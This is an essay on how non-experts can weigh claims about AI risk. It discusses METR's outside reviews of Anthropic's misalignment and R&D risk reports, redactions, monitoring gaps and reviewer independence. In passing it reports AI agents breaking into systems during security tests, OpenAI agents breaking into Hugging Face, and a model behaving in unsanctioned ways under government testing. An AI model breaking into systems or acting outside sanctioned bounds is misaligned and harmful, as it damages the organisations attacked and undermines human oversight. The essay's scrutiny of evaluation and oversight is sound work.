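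She might defend herself by saying the other fields have nothing relevant to offer, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought of academic AI. Ballantyne accepts this defence for astrology, but says dismissing a field is much easier than reliably recognising that it is worthless. She might say her own evidence settles the matter, but then it is odd that the debate continues. Or she might say her skills carry over to the other fields.

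Psychologists have studied that last claim for more than a century. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when its depth changed. But skills often fail to transfer when the new task is less similar, and people sometimes apply them where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number. Hinton's advice about training radiologists looks like a failure of this kind.

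*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges and jurors can often tell from a witness's credentials and track record when the witness is trespassing, or judging questions outside their field. They can do so because they know which field the question belongs to. Nobody has settled that for questions about superintelligent AI. A safety researcher can accuse an AI engineer of trespassing on questions about the goals of advanced systems, and the engineer can accuse the safety researcher of trespassing on questions about how AI works. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never properly explains who decides which topics belong to which experts, and that he neglects the benefits outsiders can bring. Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field was the natural home of AI risk. If he was right, everyone who gives an overall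 estimate of the risk is trespassing, and the charge can't help a novice choose between them.

Ballantyne's advice is still useful for the parts of the question that belong to an established field. He allows experts to make conditional claims, which stay within their own field. A climate scientist can say what certain gases would do if an AI released them, without having an opinion on whether it would. A novice can rely on her for that and consult other sources about the rest.

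Ballantyne thinks experts should cross into other fields only with colleagues from those fields who can test their answers. He leaves open how an expert who is a novice in the other field could know that such a colleague represents it well.

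## Who reviews AI companies' risk claims today

In 2003 a donor could read the Singularity Institute's theory online, but there was no AI system to inspect. By 2026 companies had built such systems and kept much of the evidence about them private. Employees can see that evidence, but they depend on the company for their salaries and often own shares in it. Outsiders are freer to criticise, but they usually see only what the company chooses to show them. Some companies have tried to address this by letting outside evaluators read material that isn't public.

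### What METR saw and what it concluded

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the chance that its own systems will cause a catastrophe. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an assessment of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It thinks safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment. Anthropic had Claude review the assessment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

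Three staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They say they worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic left out of the public one, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers changed some wording and small points, but none of their conclusions.

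The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

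METR agreed that risk is low because the models are weak. A newspaper could fairly have summarised this as "outside experts agree that risk is low", but it would have left out the reason, which is the most important part. If the models are safe because they are weak, that reassurance will weaken as they improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve them. Agreement based on good safeguards would have been a better guide to the safety of next year's models.

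The internal version also included examples that the public never saw, and after reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a description of what the monitoring misses could help somebody evade it. But an outsider who carefully read all 186 public pages would still have overestimated the monitoring. Watching how the experts argue, as Goldman advises, can't correct for evidence that only one of them has.

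METR had reached a similarly divided verdict in the spring, when it reviewed a February report from Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

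Outsiders can sometimes check a company's conclusion without its help by testing a model it has released. They can't do that for conclusions about an unreleased model or about the monitoring of the company's internal systems.

### More access, more redactions

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before these terms existed.

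On 5 November, METR published a second, much deeper review of Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low. But with access to the private report and a lot of other internal data, it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public about how much AI was speeding up its research with what it told METR. In the public report, Anthropic said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators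 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording is hard to call false, since 1.97 is less than two. But the difference is under 2%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and most readers would have taken "not yet" to mean that two was some way off. Only someone with both versions could have noticed how close the estimate was to two.

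According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If that is right, the loop of AI improving AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001 has partly begun, though people are still involved.

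The public can't check the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason for anyone who believes a faster race is dangerous, but a company would also want these redactions for purely commercial reasons. METR was still free to state its main conclusions and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

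METR saw little in October, and Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, METR saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the important material. METR's review was therefore better informed, but the public has to take more of it on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Another evaluator with the same access might have interpreted the evidence differently, which is a good argument for giving access to more than one.

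Giving outside reviewers access is also useful to the company. In July, Anthropic reported three hacks by its own agents, which its staff had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

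An outsider's questions had also helped the company learn something important the year before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read redacted and unredacted drafts, sent written questions and interviewed employees. Their follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about whether its training methods might make the models' written reasoning harder to monitor.

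### Whether METR is independent

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host outside evaluators, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

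The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, whereas Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and could withdraw it. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have to step aside.

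METR has publicly pointed out a miscounted survey answer and called a report far from adequate, which is some evidence that it isn't only trying to please Anthropic. But in all three reviews from 2026, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. That may well be correct, in which case a fair reviewer and a friendly one would have reached the same verdict. A harder test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

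Ahmed and colleagues worry about a single community supplying companies, universities and policy organisations, and that worry applies here too. People who know enough about these risks to review them have mostly learned from each other, so stricter rules about social ties would shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

### What insiders say when they speak

Employees already have inside access. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

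Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. By his account, researchers there see the danger clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Hibbard made a similar argument in 2003.

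Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believed and why they stayed, because he worked among them. His job gave him less authority on whether superintelligent AI would kill people, since neither company had built such a system. Giving up a well-paid career shows that he was sincere but not that he was right, and people who disagreed with him had less reason to resign publicly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

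Hubinger's 10% estimate doesn't contradict his employer's rating of "low", since the rating was for models that existed in July and his estimate covers whatever anyone builds in the next ten years. The percentage is a personal guess, like the other extinction forecasts. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence, because he is in a position to know and few companies would choose to disclose that they lack one.

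### Who may talk to the reviewer

An outside evaluator depends on employees willing to explain what the documents leave out. In October, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagreed publicly over how much such employees may say.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

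*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' account of their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored, and according to the three researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

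Both sides could be telling the truth. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something he wasn't allowed to, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against people who have caused it trouble. OpenAI has not said what the three sent or which rule it broke, and without those details one can't judge between the accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reasonably presents the affair as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

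Whoever is right, other employees will have noticed the dismissals. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Even a well-paid monitor working inside the company could learn very little if the staff are afraid of saying too much. Companies need to protect some secrets, including ones that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Clear written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the secrets and the employees.

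### Judges whom the companies didn't pick

Governments have begun to appoint their own reviewers. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over US objections. The Secretary-General had proposed them after an open call. Members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

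The selection rules call for expertise in AI "and related fields", and the members include Bengio, Google DeepMind researcher Joëlle Barral, and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. This mix is closer to Cantrill's team of accident investigators than to a committee of AI pioneers, and no single company or country can dominate the panel. But the panel's task is to summarise existing research, and it cannot demand a company's private data. To judge the strength of Anthropic's monitoring, for example, its members would have to rely on the same public pages as everyone else.

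On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors should see much more than the UN panel does, but the companies will choose them.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so an auditor may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. Setting a deadline also does not settle who is qualified, whether an auditor may own shares in the company, or whether the company can replace an auditor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion. Financial auditors have professional qualifications and long-standing rules on such conflicts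 of interest. No comparable profession yet exists for judging whether an AI system might escape human control. A firm that excels at checking whether a company followed its procedures may be unable to judge whether those procedures are adequate.

Government evaluators avoid some of these problems because the companies neither choose nor pay them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and publicly reported that the model behaved in unsanctioned ways during the tests.

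### Warnings that serve the company

Some people distrust the companies' warnings themselves. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require leading AI companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators in, and would allow the government to block dangerous training. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing a year earlier, saying its strategy relied on fear.

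Sacks has a point about the incentives. Rules that cost every company the same amount hurt small companies most, and Anthropic can easily afford evaluators. A company that warns its product may be powerful enough to end the world also makes the product sound impressive. One of Goldman's five tests is whether an expert has an interest in the outcome, and a novice who applies it should give Amodei's word less weight than the word of someone with nothing to gain.

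A company's financial interest in a claim about AI risk is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Other evidence exists, and some of it comes from people without that interest. Yudkowsky was giving much the same warning two decades before Anthropic had anything to sell, and Coxon gave up his career in the industry. People who say the danger is exaggerated often have a financial interest too, because rules would cost their companies or investments money.

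Amodei argues that Anthropic has made sacrifices for its beliefs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. Amodei's examples include supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on its models and backing export controls. Calvin's own list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of these items better, but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

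The costly steps make it less likely that the warnings are only marketing, but they don't show that the warnings are correct, because sincere people also make expensive mistakes. A company can also be sincere about the danger and still write lenient rules for itself, which seems to be Calvin's complaint more than Sacks's.

METR's reviews provide a more direct check on whether Anthropic exaggerates risk. In both places where METR could compare Anthropic's public report with its private one, the public report sounded less alarming. The public evidence made Anthropic's monitoring look stronger than the private examples did, and the public wording made its research speed-up look further from a factor of two. If Anthropic were simply trying to frighten people, one would expect the public report to be the more alarming one.
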